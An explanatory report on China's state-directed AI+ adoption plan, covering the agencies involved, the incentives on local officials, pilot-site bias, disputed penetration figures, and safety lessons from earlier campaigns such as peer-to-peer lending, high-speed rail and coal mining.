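# How State-Directed AI Adoption in China Affects Safety Standards and Deployment Risk

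## The AI+ initiative and the bodies that carry it out

The AI+ initiative (人工智能+, also written "AI Plus") is the Chinese government's plan to bring artificial intelligence into most of the country's economy, society and public administration. The State Council, China's cabinet, published it in August 2025 with numerical targets for 2027 and 2030. Ministries have since added plans for individual sectors such as manufacturing, software and city management.

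When a government sets targets for the speed of AI adoption, officials who have to show progress by a given year have a reason to put systems to use before anyone has tested them thoroughly. The same government runs regulators that write safety rules and can keep a product off the market. The balance between these pressures affects the plan's deployment risk, meaning the chance and size of harm from AI systems in use.

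### The State Council document

The founding text, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), bears the date 21 August 2025. The State Council addressed it to every provincial government and every central ministry. It covers six areas:

- Science and technology: large models for scientific research, and AI in the study of philosophy and the social sciences.
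- Industry: factories, farms and services, from design through to daily operation.
- Consumption: AI-enabled phones and computers, connected cars, home robots, companionship apps.
- People's livelihoods: virtual teachers, assisted diagnosis, elder care, AI agents in jobs that lack workers.
- Governance: city management, government paperwork, public tendering, disaster warning, policing.
- Global cooperation: open-source technology, help for poorer countries, and a central role for the United Nations in AI rules.

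The headline targets cover AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating software and accounts, and "new generation smart terminal devices", such as phones, cars and robots with AI built in. The State Council wants their penetration rate, which it did not define, to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It also wants the "intelligent economy" to be a major source of growth by 2030. By 2035, China should have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and society, though this goal has no figure attached.

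The rest of the text covers the means of carrying out the plan, including data, computing power, testing bases, open-source software, training, public money and law. A short final part assigns coordination to the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency. Regions and departments are to fit the plan to local conditions and copy what has worked elsewhere.

### How far adoption is compulsory

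The document is guidance to officials and contains no penalty for companies that don't use AI. When addressing companies, the State Council uses the verbs "encourage", "support" and "guide", so "mandated" is too strong a word for most of the initiative.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that such texts, unlike American legislation, do not specify who does what, under which authority and with how much money. They signal that the top leadership cares about a technology and that officials who advance it can expect better performance marks and faster promotion. Private firms and investors have historically followed in the hope of subsidies. Haiqing Yu quotes an official slogan for the arrangement: the government builds the stage, and enterprises put on the show. The state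 still plays a substantial part, as Yu (2026) describes in *China's Approach to AI*. It supplies energy, data centres and trained people, then lets firms compete.

Pressure is heavier on organisations that the state owns or runs. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) oversees the big central state firms. At a meeting on AI+ in February 2025, six months before the State Council document, its chairman, Zhang Yuzhuo, told them to raise their "political stance" and show more urgency, China Daily reported. State firms also had to nominate managers and technical staff to attend an AI seminar that SASAC's training centre announced for May 2026, according to Trivium China's *SASAC pushes SOEs to get serious about AI adoption* (2026). Yu notes that China requires AI education in primary and secondary schools. A private manufacturer can ignore AI+ without breaking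 any rule, though it may forgo public support.

Because the document places no legal duty on companies, it contains no safety conditions that a company could breach. Such conditions have to come from separate regulations and standards.

### Two aims in one text

The State Council seeks both fast experimentation and risk control in the same document. Item 10, on the environment for applications, calls for better "trial-and-error and fault tolerance management systems", which protect people whose experiments fail. Sheehan calls the wider effect "policy as permission", meaning that an enterprising official gains some political cover to try things with AI and is a little less afraid of punishment if they go wrong.

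In Item 14, the State Council names opaque models, hallucinations (false output that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic bias as risks. It calls for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. It also calls for "categorized and graded management", under which the strictness of the rules varies with the kind of use.

In principle the two items are compatible, since a government can tolerate failure in a shopping assistant and forbid it in a hospital. The wording of the six areas suggests different levels of caution. AI in diagnosis should spread "in an orderly fashion" and AI in government affairs in a "safe, steady, and orderly" one, while companionship apps should develop faster. But the State Council did not specify where one level ends and the next begins. It also set percentages and years for adoption but no number or deadline for risk control, so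 officials can be measurably behind on adoption but not on safety.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety (protection against accidents) and security (protection against deliberate harm), so anyone translating these policies into English has to choose between them each time. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) uses *anquan* to cover detecting deepfakes, protecting training data and reducing hallucinations. The first two are defences against attackers, while the third concerns whether the product works properly. A promise to strengthen *anquan* may therefore mean better-tested products, stronger cyber defence, tighter political control of content, or some mixture of these.

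### The agencies

The State Council issued the plan, but according to Sheehan, the NDRC is its real author. The NDRC's main interest is growth. Within weeks of the August document, it issued a plan for AI in energy, written with the National Energy Administration. It can also influence other agencies' rules. A 2025 paper by Singer and Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes "macro-policy orientation consistency evaluations", which review new regulations for their likely effect on the economy and on business confidence. A costly safety rule can meet resistance in these reviews. However, the NDRC does take some account of harm. Sheehan heard rumours that it was increasingly worried about unemployment from AI, and its March 2026 work report called for faster work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI safety risks.

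The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) began by managing internet content, and controlling information is still its main concern. It has the most direct power to stop a product, because companies need its clearance before they release a generative model to the public. According to Sheehan, the CAC essentially blocked the wide release of large language models for the first eight months of 2023, then made companies wait months for what amounted to a licence.

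The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) wants Chinese industry to upgrade, and it leads the plans for manufacturing and software. It also regulates the safety of products it promotes. The manufacturing plan provides for safety assessments of cars with automated driving and for pilot programmes that decide whether they can enter the market, so MIIT can block the sale of such a car. Its minister, Li Lecheng, told the press in March 2026 that AI must remain under human control, and singled out safety as a point to "especially emphasize".

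TC260, the national committee that drafts cybersecurity standards, turns broad rules into technical requirements. It cannot block anything by itself, but its requirements gain force when a regulator relies on them. Singer and Sheehan associate it with the CAC and say its draft security requirements for generative AI gave developers a clearer, though still burdensome, way to comply. MIIT has its own AI standards committee, and in the manufacturing plan it lists both that committee and a TC260 working group among the bodies that should lead.

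Eight bodies, including the CAC and the NDRC, jointly issued the manufacturing plan. The CAC, which screens AI models, has therefore also endorsed targets for their adoption, so the agencies don't divide neatly into a safety camp and a growth camp.

### Four policy eras since 2017

The balance among these agencies has shifted several times. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four eras and explain the changes between them by arguing that Chinese leaders loosen control over AI when they feel technologically weak and tighten it when they feel strong.

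| Era | Dates | What the leadership did |
|---|---|---|
| Go-Go | 2017 to early 2020 | Set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, invested heavily, regulated little |
| Crackdown | 2020 to late 2022 | Fined and investigated technology companies, wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
| Catch-Up | Late 2022 to early 2025 | Softened its rules on generative AI to help companies and the economy |
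| Crossroads | From early 2025 | Pushed adoption and tightened some controls at the same time |

The first era began with a national AI plan under the Ministry of Science and Technology. Leaders believed China was behind, and investment grew. Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017. By 2020 Chinese firms dominated the global market for facial recognition, and many in the Communist Party thought the country had largely caught up. The economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021 and seemed strong enough to withstand a crackdown. During this period the CAC became dominant, and the e-commerce company Alibaba received a $2.8 billion fine.

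In November 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ended that confidence while the economy was faltering. In April 2023, the CAC proposed requiring developers to guarantee that all their training data and output were true and accurate, which no developer could have done. Scholars and companies objected. The final rules of July 2023 were milder, and the NDRC was listed as the second signatory, after the CAC. Then in early 2025, the start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed close to the best American ones. Confidence returned, but the economy stayed weak. Singer and Sheehan had not seen the two move in opposite directions since 2017, and they left open which would prevail.

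The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three completed eras. In Singer and Sheehan's account, technological confidence and economic strength rose and fell together in those years, so it is hard to tell which led to tighter control. The first era fits the economic part of the explanation poorly, because regulation stayed light even though growth held steady at about 6.5 percent.

The pattern is also less reassuring because the crackdown mostly tightened control over information and powerful companies. Singer and Sheehan contrast this with the safety and ethical questions then being discussed in the West. Confident leaders may well strengthen *anquan* without making a medical chatbot or a self-driving car less likely to fail.

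### The plan since 2025

Singer and Sheehan wrote before the August document, when AI+ was still what they called a "policy meme", a rallying cry without a plan of action. It has since become central to national policy. In March 2026 the legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, China's main policy programme for 2026 to 2030. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, from the newsletter aisafetychina (2026), reviews all 30 mentions of AI in the plan and finds many formulations nearly identical to those in the August document. The new plan focuses on putting AI to productive use, whereas the previous one treated it mainly as a field of research. Its passages on safety are also longer, and include stronger algorithm registration and security assessments, as well as risk management over an AI system's whole life cycle. The only specific dangers they mention are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches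 of privacy.

The sector plans turn the general aims into numerical targets. MIIT and its partners want 1,000 high-level industrial agents, 500 typical uses for others to copy and 1,000 exemplary companies by 2027. They also propose to "research and formulate" safety standards for grading AI systems, evaluating them and responding to emergencies in industry, so these standards were still unwritten when the targets were set.

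MIIT's software plan of September 2026 has the same structure. It aims to bring AI coding tools to more than 20,000 major software companies and create 100 showcase applications based on agents in industry by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026). A senior MIIT official, Wang Weiwei, later told 崔 (Cui, 2026), in *“人工智能+软件”专项行动实施方案印发*, that the ministry would build safety requirements into every stage and implement them alongside adoption. For products, Wang said, this means controllable behaviour and a full record of the software's actions. These requirements are sensible for an agent with access to someone's accounts, but MIIT has not yet completed the norms that Wang said should accompany them.

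On 2 December 2026, a group of authorities under the housing ministry issued guidelines for city management. The guidelines cover AI models and agents for urban renewal, construction supervision and municipal facilities, with a number of flagship projects due by 2030, according to Xinhua's *China seeks to empower urban governance with AI* (2026).

Top officials also almost always mention AI adoption and security together. In June 2026 the State Council urged both faster large-scale commercial use of AI and respect for the "bottom line of AI security", in a single sentence of Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026). On 9 October the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council (中共中央 国务院, 2026) ordered the full implementation of AI+ and, in the same paragraph, the creation of systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.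 A week later the State Council heard a progress report on AI+ and asked for more applications in the real economy, different measures for different industries and stronger risk assessment, according to another Xinhua report also titled *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026).

President Xi Jinping used similar language about monitoring, warning and emergency response at a Politburo study session in April 2025, and it reappeared in the AI+ document that August and in the Five-Year Plan. The repetition suggests that senior leaders were concerned. It also suggests that the systems were unfinished in October 2026, since the leadership was still giving orders to build them.

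Observers disagree about whether the leadership now feels strong. According to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), many researchers noticed an air of confidence in the Five-Year Plan, and one recalled that five years earlier policymakers had mostly feared falling too far behind the United States. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the business magazine Caixin, found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", even though Chinese developers had made seven of the world's 28 smartest language models by one index. If the leadership does feel confident, Singer and Sheehan's pattern would suggest that tighter control will follow. The 2026 texts do contain more about governance than their predecessors, but they keep the push for adoption, and aisafetychina saw no sign in March that a comprehensive AI law was imminent.

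## How local officials turn a national target into deployments

The State Council's percentages apply to the whole country, but provinces, cities and counties decide what to buy, build and subsidise. The process usually starts with a signal from the central government, with career rewards attached. Local officials then write a plan, spend public money, set up a showcase project and report success. Most of the incentives in this process favour speed, and some distort what the central government learns about whether a system works.

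### Call and response

In the process Sheehan calls "call-and-response", the leadership signals a priority, and ministries, local officials, companies, investors and universities do what they can to advance it. The ministries responded quickly to AI+. MIIT and its partners had drawn up their manufacturing plan by 25 December 2025, four months after the State Council document.

Local responses to the 2017 national AI plan varied widely. Sheehan's examples include:

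- Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing, where transport officials could demonstrate driverless cars with the technology company Baidu.
- A police branch in Beijing that spent 2.75 million yuan ($437,000) on software for tracking people through security cameras.
- A university in Shandong that opened a research centre for medical and marine AI.
- A development zone in Nanjing that put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into an AI investment fund and offered each firm that moved there 5 million yuan for research.

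Sheehan considers many such projects wasteful individually, but together they can still be worthwhile if the technology is useful in enough places. That argument works for economic growth but less well for safety, because a useful system in one city does not make up for a dangerous one in another.

The political cover of "policy as permission" matters most where money is short, because some changes cost almost nothing. For instance, universities can give students credit for open-source work, and judges may take the AI+ document as a hint to favour AI developers in data and copyright disputes.

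*Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* finds that the share of ten cities' regulatory documents that authorised, called for or built on local experiments rose between 2010 and 2019. This is evidence against the view of some scholars that Xi's centralisation of power has sharply reduced such experiments. One explanation in the literature is that officials now experiment where the centre has asked them to. If so, they can use AI+ to justify an unusually wide range of experiments, because its six areas cover most of what a local government does.

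### Career rewards

Local officials respond to national targets because their superiors decide their careers. FPRI (2024), an American foreign policy institute, describes a "one level down" system in which the Communist Party's central Organization Department appoints and reviews provincial officials, and a similar annual process below the provinces determines promotions and raises. Officials compete to show that they have carried out the central agenda, in what scholars call a political tournament.

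Since 2013, local officials have improved their promotion prospects by complying with central orders rather than by devising new policies. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) traced 115,679 policy keywords through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020 and found that about 80 percent of new policy ideas in that period started with local governments. Before 2013, a one-standard-deviation increase in local innovation raised an official's promotion prospects by about 8 percent. After that, the advantage disappeared, and quick, thorough compliance with central orders brought a similar gain. Local governments also became twice as likely to copy central directives word for word.

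Copying central priorities can produce projects that don't suit local conditions. Luo and colleagues found that top-down industrial policies matched local industry and private investment 18 to 22 percent less well. For example, central mandates for wind farms in provinces with little wind produced "ghost" facilities. The study's data end five years before the AI+ document, but a county that installs AI mainly because the centre wants it may also lack the data and staff to run it well. If nobody on site can check the system, it may go on producing wrong answers, so the harm could go beyond wasted money.

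### Local plans and target escalation

The Development and Reform Commission of Chongqing, a provincial-level municipality in the southwest, has drafted an AI+ plan for 2026 to 2030. The commission is the local counterpart of the NDRC. One of the plan's nine chapters covers safety, including legal norms, risk prevention and different levels of supervision for different uses. It is about four pages long, compared with about fifteen for the chapter on where to apply AI. Page counts are a crude measure of priorities, but the proportions are similar to those in the State Council document.

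Local plans often go beyond the national one through target escalation, in which each level of government sets a higher target or an earlier deadline than the level above it. The best evidence comes from targets for economic growth, which *Target Setting in Tournaments* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019, *Economic Journal*) examines. According to the 2017 working-paper version, provincial five-year targets were typically 10 to 30 percent higher than the national one, and cities added another two to three percentage points to the provincial figure. These targets were guidelines with no legal force, much like those of AI+.

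Li and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of a contest. Suppose that *k* officials compete for one promotion worth *V* to the winner, and that effort *x* costs each of them ½*cx*², where *c* measures how hard the work is. If all try equally hard, each has a 1/*k* chance of winning, so competing is worthwhile only while

*V*/*k* ≥ ½*cx*²

The most effort a superior can get from each official is therefore √(2*V*/*kc*), which rises as the number of competitors falls. China has 31 provincial units, but a province has on average only 10 or 11 cities and a city 8 or 9 counties. Officials at the lower levels therefore have a better chance of winning, so their superiors can set higher targets without making anyone give up. In the growth data, provinces with more cities tend to set lower targets, as the model predicts.

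In the model, an official who faces an impossible target may stop trying. A real official can also exaggerate the results or launch something that counts towards the target but doesn't work properly.

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose the central government wants 100 AI projects from a region, and the province, the city and the county each raise the figure by 20 percent:

| Level | Target |
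|---|---|
| Central government | 100 |
| Province | 120 |
| City | 144 |
| County | about 173 |

If the deadline and the number of staff stay the same, each project gets about 42 percent less time. Raising the target by 10 percent at each level would give 133 projects, and raising it by 30 percent would give about 220.

Li and colleagues studied growth, so their percentages may not carry over to AI. Escalation also requires a target that officials can count. Sheehan asked several people, including some Chinese people with legal or policy backgrounds, whether the 70 percent target covers the six priority areas or the whole economy, and got differing answers. Local governments can more easily compete on the number of agents, factories or showcase projects than on that target.

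Escalation also depends on what the leadership rewards. In May 2014 Xi announced a "New Normal" of modest growth, in which GDP would count for less in officials' evaluations. The share of provinces with annual growth targets above the national one fell from 100 percent in 2012 to 84 percent in 2016. This suggests that the leadership could weaken the race to adopt AI by changing how it evaluates officials. It could also get officials to compete on safety, but it would need a measurable safety result.

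### Subsidies and procurement

Local governments pay for much of the response to national targets. *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, from Stanford's China economy centre (SCCEI), reports that fiscal subsidies appear in 48 percent of city-level industrial policies, compared with 25 percent of central ones. Infrastructure investment appears in 23 percent of city policies and 11 percent of central ones. SCCEI attributes the difference to cities' freedom to experiment and their competition for investment, jobs and political recognition. The central government relies more on regulation and control of market access.

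This division of labour matters for safety because the local bodies that hand out subsidies want activity in their own area, while central agencies hold most of the power to keep a product off the market. A city can attach safety conditions to a subsidy, but a company may then move to a city that sets fewer conditions. Local subsidies have rewarded acts as different as registering an algorithm and using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent.

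### Pilots and demonstration projects

China often tries a policy in a few places before extending it to the whole country. Officials call the trial sites "experimentation points" and turn successful ones into "demonstration zones" for others to copy. In principle this is a good way to introduce a risky technology, because mistakes stay local.

In *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021), Wang and Yang used 19,812 government documents to reconstruct 633 policy experiments that 98 central ministries and commissions began between 1980 and 2020. To test how well policy experimentation works, they compared the places that took part in each experiment with those that did not.

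The NDRC's guidance asks for representative sites, but in 80.7 percent of the experiments the chosen places were richer on average than the others. Wang and Yang found that this bias was slightly greater in simpler experiments, which counts against one nonpolitical explanation, that complicated trials need capable administrators. They attribute nearly half of the bias to politics. Local leaders with better chances of promotion joined more experiments, and a province received 28.8 percent more experiments from a ministry when the new minister had previously worked there.

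Officials also put extra effort into trials. Local governments raised spending in the relevant field by about 5 percent during a trial, and by more when their leaders had strong career incentives. Wang and Yang found no such increase in other places when the policy went national. Officials who took part in a successful trial were 22.3 percent more likely to be promoted, but those who took part in a failed one saw no such gain.

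The central government did not fully correct for any of this. When a pilot site received a windfall from land sales, its policy was more likely to become national, although the money had no bearing on the policy's merits. After the national rollout, places that resembled the pilot sites benefited more than others. The version published in the Journal of Political Economy (Wang and Yang, 2025) retains all three main findings, on site selection, extra effort and the centre's interpretation of results.

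AI+ relies heavily on the same method. In November 2026 the NDRC said it wanted more "models and benchmarks" of AI use and further work on national pilot bases in manufacturing, energy, transport and healthcare, the business outlet Yicai reported. China already has more than 30 such bases, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). One of them, in the eastern city of Jinan, is to produce 20 demonstrations of AI in industrial software for others to copy.

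If AI pilots have the same biases, their safety records will look better than those of later deployments. A pilot hospital may have clean data, extra engineers and doctors who check every output. The same diagnostic system could make more errors in a poor county hospital, with fewer people to catch them. Wang and Yang did not study AI or safety, so the size of this effect is unknown. Retesting each system at ordinary sites, without the extra staff and money, would help measure it.

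Pilots still stop some bad ideas. About 46 percent of the experiments never became national policy. But the government rarely cancelled failed experiments openly. It usually just stopped expanding them, which makes it harder for other places to learn what went wrong.

### What the 80 percent figure counts

The sequence ends with officials reporting success. In late 2026 the NDRC said AI's overall penetration rate in China's key industries was more than 80 percent. Xinhua and People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported the figure without defining "penetration" or listing the key industries. People's Daily added that 20 industries, including steel, cars and pharmaceuticals, had set up more than 1,000 uses of AI.

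The 80 percent figure refers to industries, while China's 70 percent target for 2027 refers to the use of smart devices, agents and similar applications. The figure therefore doesn't show that China has beaten its target a year early.

Other official figures are much lower. MIIT found that just over 30 percent of larger manufacturers used AI in the first half of 2026, according to People's Daily Online. *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%* (马 and 汪, 2026) reported results from a state research centre for industrial information security, which put AI use in key manufacturing scenarios at 34.2 percent, up 5.5 percentage points in a year. Only 10.6 percent of larger manufacturers used large AI models to change how they worked. But Economic Daily reported that the country's top-ranked smart factories used AI in over 70 percent of business scenarios.

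| Measure | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| "Overall penetration" in key industries | Over 80% | Xinhua, from the NDRC |
| Business scenarios with AI in top-ranked smart factories | Over 70% | Economic Daily |
| AI use in key manufacturing scenarios | 34.2% | 马 and 汪 |
| Larger manufacturers that use AI | Over 30% | People's Daily Online, from MIIT |
| Larger manufacturers that use large models | 10.6% | 马 and 汪 |

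All of these numbers could be correct. Suppose officials list 24 key industries and find some use of AI in 20 of them. They could report 83 percent penetration even if only a third of the firms in those industries used it. The NDRC may have used another method, but the 80 percent figure can't describe the share of ordinary manufacturers that use AI unless MIIT's figure is badly wrong.

Counts of projects depend just as much on definitions. According to National Business Daily, NDRC official Wang Ruomeng said at a press conference on 3 November 2026 that China had more than 56,000 smart factories. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) quoted Wang as saying at the same event that there were more than 10,000 "advanced-level" ones. The larger number presumably includes lower-grade factories.

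The figures in the table all come from the Chinese government or state media, so none is independent. For comparison, the consulting firm McKinsey found that only about 20 percent of industrial companies worldwide had applied AI at scale in their core business, according to 新华网's *AI应用加速渗透三大产业 场景与规模优势显现* (2026). Sheehan also cites a sceptical assessment in the newsletter ChinAI, which described the adoption of DeepSeek by state firms and local governments in 2025 as "shallow, narrow, and slow".

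Deployment risk depends more on how deeply AI is used than on the penetration rate. A chatbot that drafts memos and a controller that runs a furnace may each count as one use, although a failure of the controller could kill someone. The official measures also leave out errors, accidents and abandoned systems, so a rising penetration rate is not evidence that the systems work safely.

### What slows adoption

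Local governments have less money than they had for earlier technology campaigns. Revenue from land sales has fallen, and tax revenue has been mostly flat since 2021. Sheehan cites estimates from the research firm Rhodium Group that fiscal revenue fell from about 25 percent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 percent in 2025. Some local governments have left employees and contractors unpaid. Sheehan argues that without money for subsidies and purchases, AI+ consists of exhortations with no new incentives.

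The shortage of money is less severe in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Guangdong province, which also have much of the country's technical talent. Adoption may therefore go furthest where governments can best afford to do it properly. In poorer places, lack of money may prevent some risky deployments, but it may also lead officials to install a cheap system and save on testing and maintenance.

Private investors have been cautious too. Investment in Chinese AI companies peaked in 2021 at about $25 billion in 974 deals and fell to $8.6 billion in 510 deals in 2024. By early September 2025, the total for the year was $5.7 billion, compared with around $100 billion in the rest of the world. Sheehan attributes part of the decline to broken trust after the regulatory crackdown. People's Daily reported that investment in information services rose 20.5 percent in the first ten months of 2026, but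 that figure is not limited to AI or venture capital, so we can't use it to judge whether the start-ups that fit AI into factories have found funding.

AI is also hard to integrate into factories. During the "Internet Plus" campaign of 2015, a restaurant could join a delivery platform and start taking orders, but a factory that adopts AI may have to reorganise its production, and its machines and computer systems often use incompatible data formats. Yang Chao, a researcher at a State Council think tank, told China Daily that strict data and reliability requirements, varied production conditions and cost were the main obstacles in manufacturing, more than the limits of the models.

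Reliability requirements act as a safety check, because a manufacturer that loses money whenever a production line stops has good reason to test a system before deploying it. That check is weaker in a government office, where much of the harm from a wrong answer falls on the public. State-owned companies are the easiest for the leadership to mobilise, but Sheehan notes that they are not known for technical talent or for adapting quickly to new technology.

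The leadership has objected to some of the competition. In July 2025, at a national conference on urban work, Xi asked whether every province had to develop the same industries, and named AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. A month later, the State Council told every province to carry out AI+. The two positions are compatible if a province uses AI in its existing industries without trying to build an AI industry. But some local plans do both. Chongqing's draft has one chapter on using AI and another on building an AI industry, including local clusters of AI companies.

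Duplication was a problem before AI+. *Decoding China's Industrial Policies* identifies overcapacity and an inefficient spread of industries across regions as possible downsides of Chinese industrial policy. Singer, in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, warns that AI+ could produce similar waste unless local governments coordinate. In Xinhua's December report, Zhu Keli, who heads a Chinese economic research institute, called for steady expansion in education, healthcare and public governance, without rushing to follow the trend. These warnings give cautious officials some justification for going slowly, but carry no penalty for those who rush.

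### Credit for launches and blame for accidents

A launch gives an official a date, a project name and a number to report. Good safety work often produces no event to report, and a superior can't easily tell a prevented accident from one that was never going to happen. Judging by Wang and Yang's promotion figures, an official who halts a pilot because it looks dangerous gives up the career benefit of a success, even if halting it was the right decision.

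A minimum safety target would only partly help. In *Minimum Performance Targets, Multitasking, and Incentives*, Cao, Weng and colleagues used daily pollution data to study air-quality targets for Chinese cities. Air quality worsened once a city was certain to meet its target, which suggests that officials then turned their attention back to the economy. If officials treat AI tests the same way, they will aim to pass and do little more.

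The strongest objection to this account is that China does punish officials after accidents. Under rules issued in 2018, a local leader held responsible for a work-safety accident cannot be promoted for a set period. One fatal accident can therefore hurt an official's career more than a successful launch would help it. This should encourage caution with driverless vehicles, chemical plants and other systems whose failures are sudden and visible.

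Safety concerns may speed up adoption in some places. The NDRC wants to give priority to AI in mining, work at height and disaster response, where machines can take over dangerous jobs. People's Daily describes a lithium mine in the Kunlun mountains where more than 50 driverless trucks operate while staff monitor them from a control room. If the trucks work well, fewer workers are exposed to accidents and local officials get a showcase project that can help their careers.

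The work-safety rules offer much less protection against a wrong benefits decision, a missed diagnosis or a leak of personal data. These harms may emerge slowly, and investigators may struggle to decide whether the software, its user or the official who bought it was at fault. The "fault tolerance" that the State Council promised for AI experiments makes responsibility even less clear. Fear of punishment can also lead officials to hide an accident, so other users would not be warned.

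Officials also change posts frequently, so a successor may have to deal with harm that takes several years to appear. Luo and colleagues found that adoption of a policy dropped by about 40 percent as soon as the politician who created it left. An AI system may lose its main supporter in the same way, while the office that installed it still has to pay for updates, monitoring and repairs.

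## What earlier industrial campaigns did to safety

China's leaders have pushed new industries in this way before, and people sometimes died or lost their savings before there were adequate rules. Peer-to-peer lending, high-speed rail, coal mining and electric vehicles all grew fast under official pressure. They differed in how long the government took to correct the harm and whether the correction lasted. These differences help in judging AI+.

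### Internet Plus and peer-to-peer lending

AI+ takes its name and form from Internet Plus, a plan the State Council issued in July 2015. The plan listed eleven areas in which the internet should change the economy, including "inclusive finance" and AI itself. Sheehan, who observed the campaign firsthand, believes it had a real effect. Local governments had cash to spend, investors followed them, and many of the new companies raised productivity.

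Peer-to-peer lending platforms matched savers with borrowers for a fee and in principle took no risk themselves. The first Chinese platforms opened in 2007, when there were no specific rules for them. In July 2015 ten agencies published guidance that encouraged innovation in internet finance and made the banking regulator responsible for these platforms, but binding rules came only in August 2016. At its peak the industry had about 5,000 platforms and handled around 3 trillion yuan of loans a year.

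Many platforms promised fixed returns, pooled the money and paid earlier investors with later investors' deposits. The best-known, Ezubao, opened in 2014, advertised on state television and took more than 50 billion yuan from about 900,000 people. It paid interest on time, so its customers had little reason to complain until police closed it in December 2015. A former manager then admitted that more than 95 percent of its investment projects were fake.

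The 2016 rules banned pooling and guarantees, required platforms to keep customers' money at a bank, and capped what one person could borrow on a platform at 200,000 yuan. But they left registration to the financial offices of local governments, which had courted the industry for growth and tax revenue. The authorities missed their June 2018 deadline for completing registration. That summer, well over a hundred platforms failed, and investors travelled to Beijing to protest.

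The correction lasted only because regulators eventually gave up on making peer-to-peer lending safe and the government shut the industry down. In November 2020, five years after Ezubao's collapse, the banking regulator announced that no platforms were left. Its chairman, Guo Shuqing, had said in August that investors were still owed more than 800 billion yuan.

### High-speed rail and the Wenzhou collision

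China had almost no high-speed railway in 2007 and about 8,000 kilometres by the end of 2010. The Ministry of Railways planned the lines, ran the trains, approved the equipment and supervised safety. Its minister, Liu Zhijun, promoted "leapfrog development" and pressed builders to open lines early.

On the evening of 23 July 2011 a high-speed train ran into the back of another near the eastern city of Wenzhou. Carriages fell from a viaduct, 40 people died and 172 were injured. The State Council's inquiry, published that December, traced the collision to a sequence of failures:

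1. Lightning blew a fuse in signalling equipment at Wenzhou South station.
2. The equipment went on using the last reading from before the fault, which showed an empty track, so the signal stayed green.
3. Lightning also disrupted a circuit in the track, and the automatic protection system stopped the first train there.
4. Controllers sent the second train into the same stretch, and its driver had too little warning to stop.

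The equipment showed a green signal when it failed, though railway engineers design signals to turn red in that case. The inquiry blamed its developer, a state-owned institute that had rushed the design, and the ministry, which had allowed the equipment into service without proper review or a field trial. The inquiry held 54 officials responsible, including Liu, whom the leadership had already removed over corruption.

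Within weeks the government cut train speeds, suspended approvals of new lines and ordered safety checks across the network. Liu's successor had already announced lower speeds in April. In March 2013 the government abolished the ministry and split its work between a company that runs the trains and a separate administration that regulates them.

The safety record has also lasted. The network passed 50,000 kilometres in 2025 without another high-speed collision on that scale, although a train derailed in Guizhou province in 2022 after hitting a mudslide, killing the driver. Trains on the Beijing–Shanghai line have run at 350 kilometres an hour since 2017, faster than when the line opened in 2011, so lower speeds alone do not explain the record.

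Railway officials could not have hidden the collision. When workers buried part of the wreckage at the site, passengers and journalists spread the news on the microblog service Weibo, and public anger grew. The State Council then removed railway officials from the inquiry team, which made it easier for investigators to blame the ministry.

### Coal mines under local control

Coal mining shows the danger of letting the authority that profits from an industry also supervise it. In 2001 the head of China's safety bureaucracy admitted that the country's coal mines had a death rate 11 times Russia's and 15 times India's.

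In March 1998, the central government handed the large "key state" coal mines to the provinces to make the mines more profitable. The provinces received the tax revenue and the power to supervise safety. In February 2001, a new national regulator, the State Administration of Coal Mine Safety, took over safety supervision, while the provinces continued to manage the mines.

In *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths*, Jia and Nie (2011) used these two changes to test whether local control made mines more dangerous. They compared death rates at key state mines under local and central supervision in 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005, allowing for each province's long-term trend. Local control raised the death rate by about half of the average, which was 2.5 deaths per million tonnes of coal.

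Something else could have made mines more dangerous everywhere in those years, so Jia and Nie also compared provinces. They traced the careers of all 71 vice-governors responsible for safety and assumed that those born in the province could collude more easily with mine managers. Under local control, provinces with a native vice-governor had about 4 more deaths per million tonnes than the others, when the average for those years was 3.3. The gap did not exist before 1998 and disappeared after 2001.

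These estimates are imprecise because they cover only 22 provinces, and the main results are only weakly significant under a stricter calculation of the margin of error. The published version, *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2017), keeps both findings but describes the first as a correlation. The 2001 change is still informative because the government moved the supervisors and left the managers in place.

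Jia and Nie explain the pattern with a model of a mine, a local official and a central government that cannot see how the mine works. The mine can use a safe method or a cheaper, dangerous one, and it bribes the official to permit the second. Let *p* be the chance of an accident, *m* the chance that someone detects it, and *R* the value of the career that the official would then lose. Collusion is worthwhile for the official when

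gain from higher output and bribes > *m* × *p* × *R*

Local control increases the left side because more of the revenue stays in the province. Press coverage increases *m*. In the data, provinces that published more newspapers per person had fewer deaths, though Jia and Nie call this finding very preliminary.

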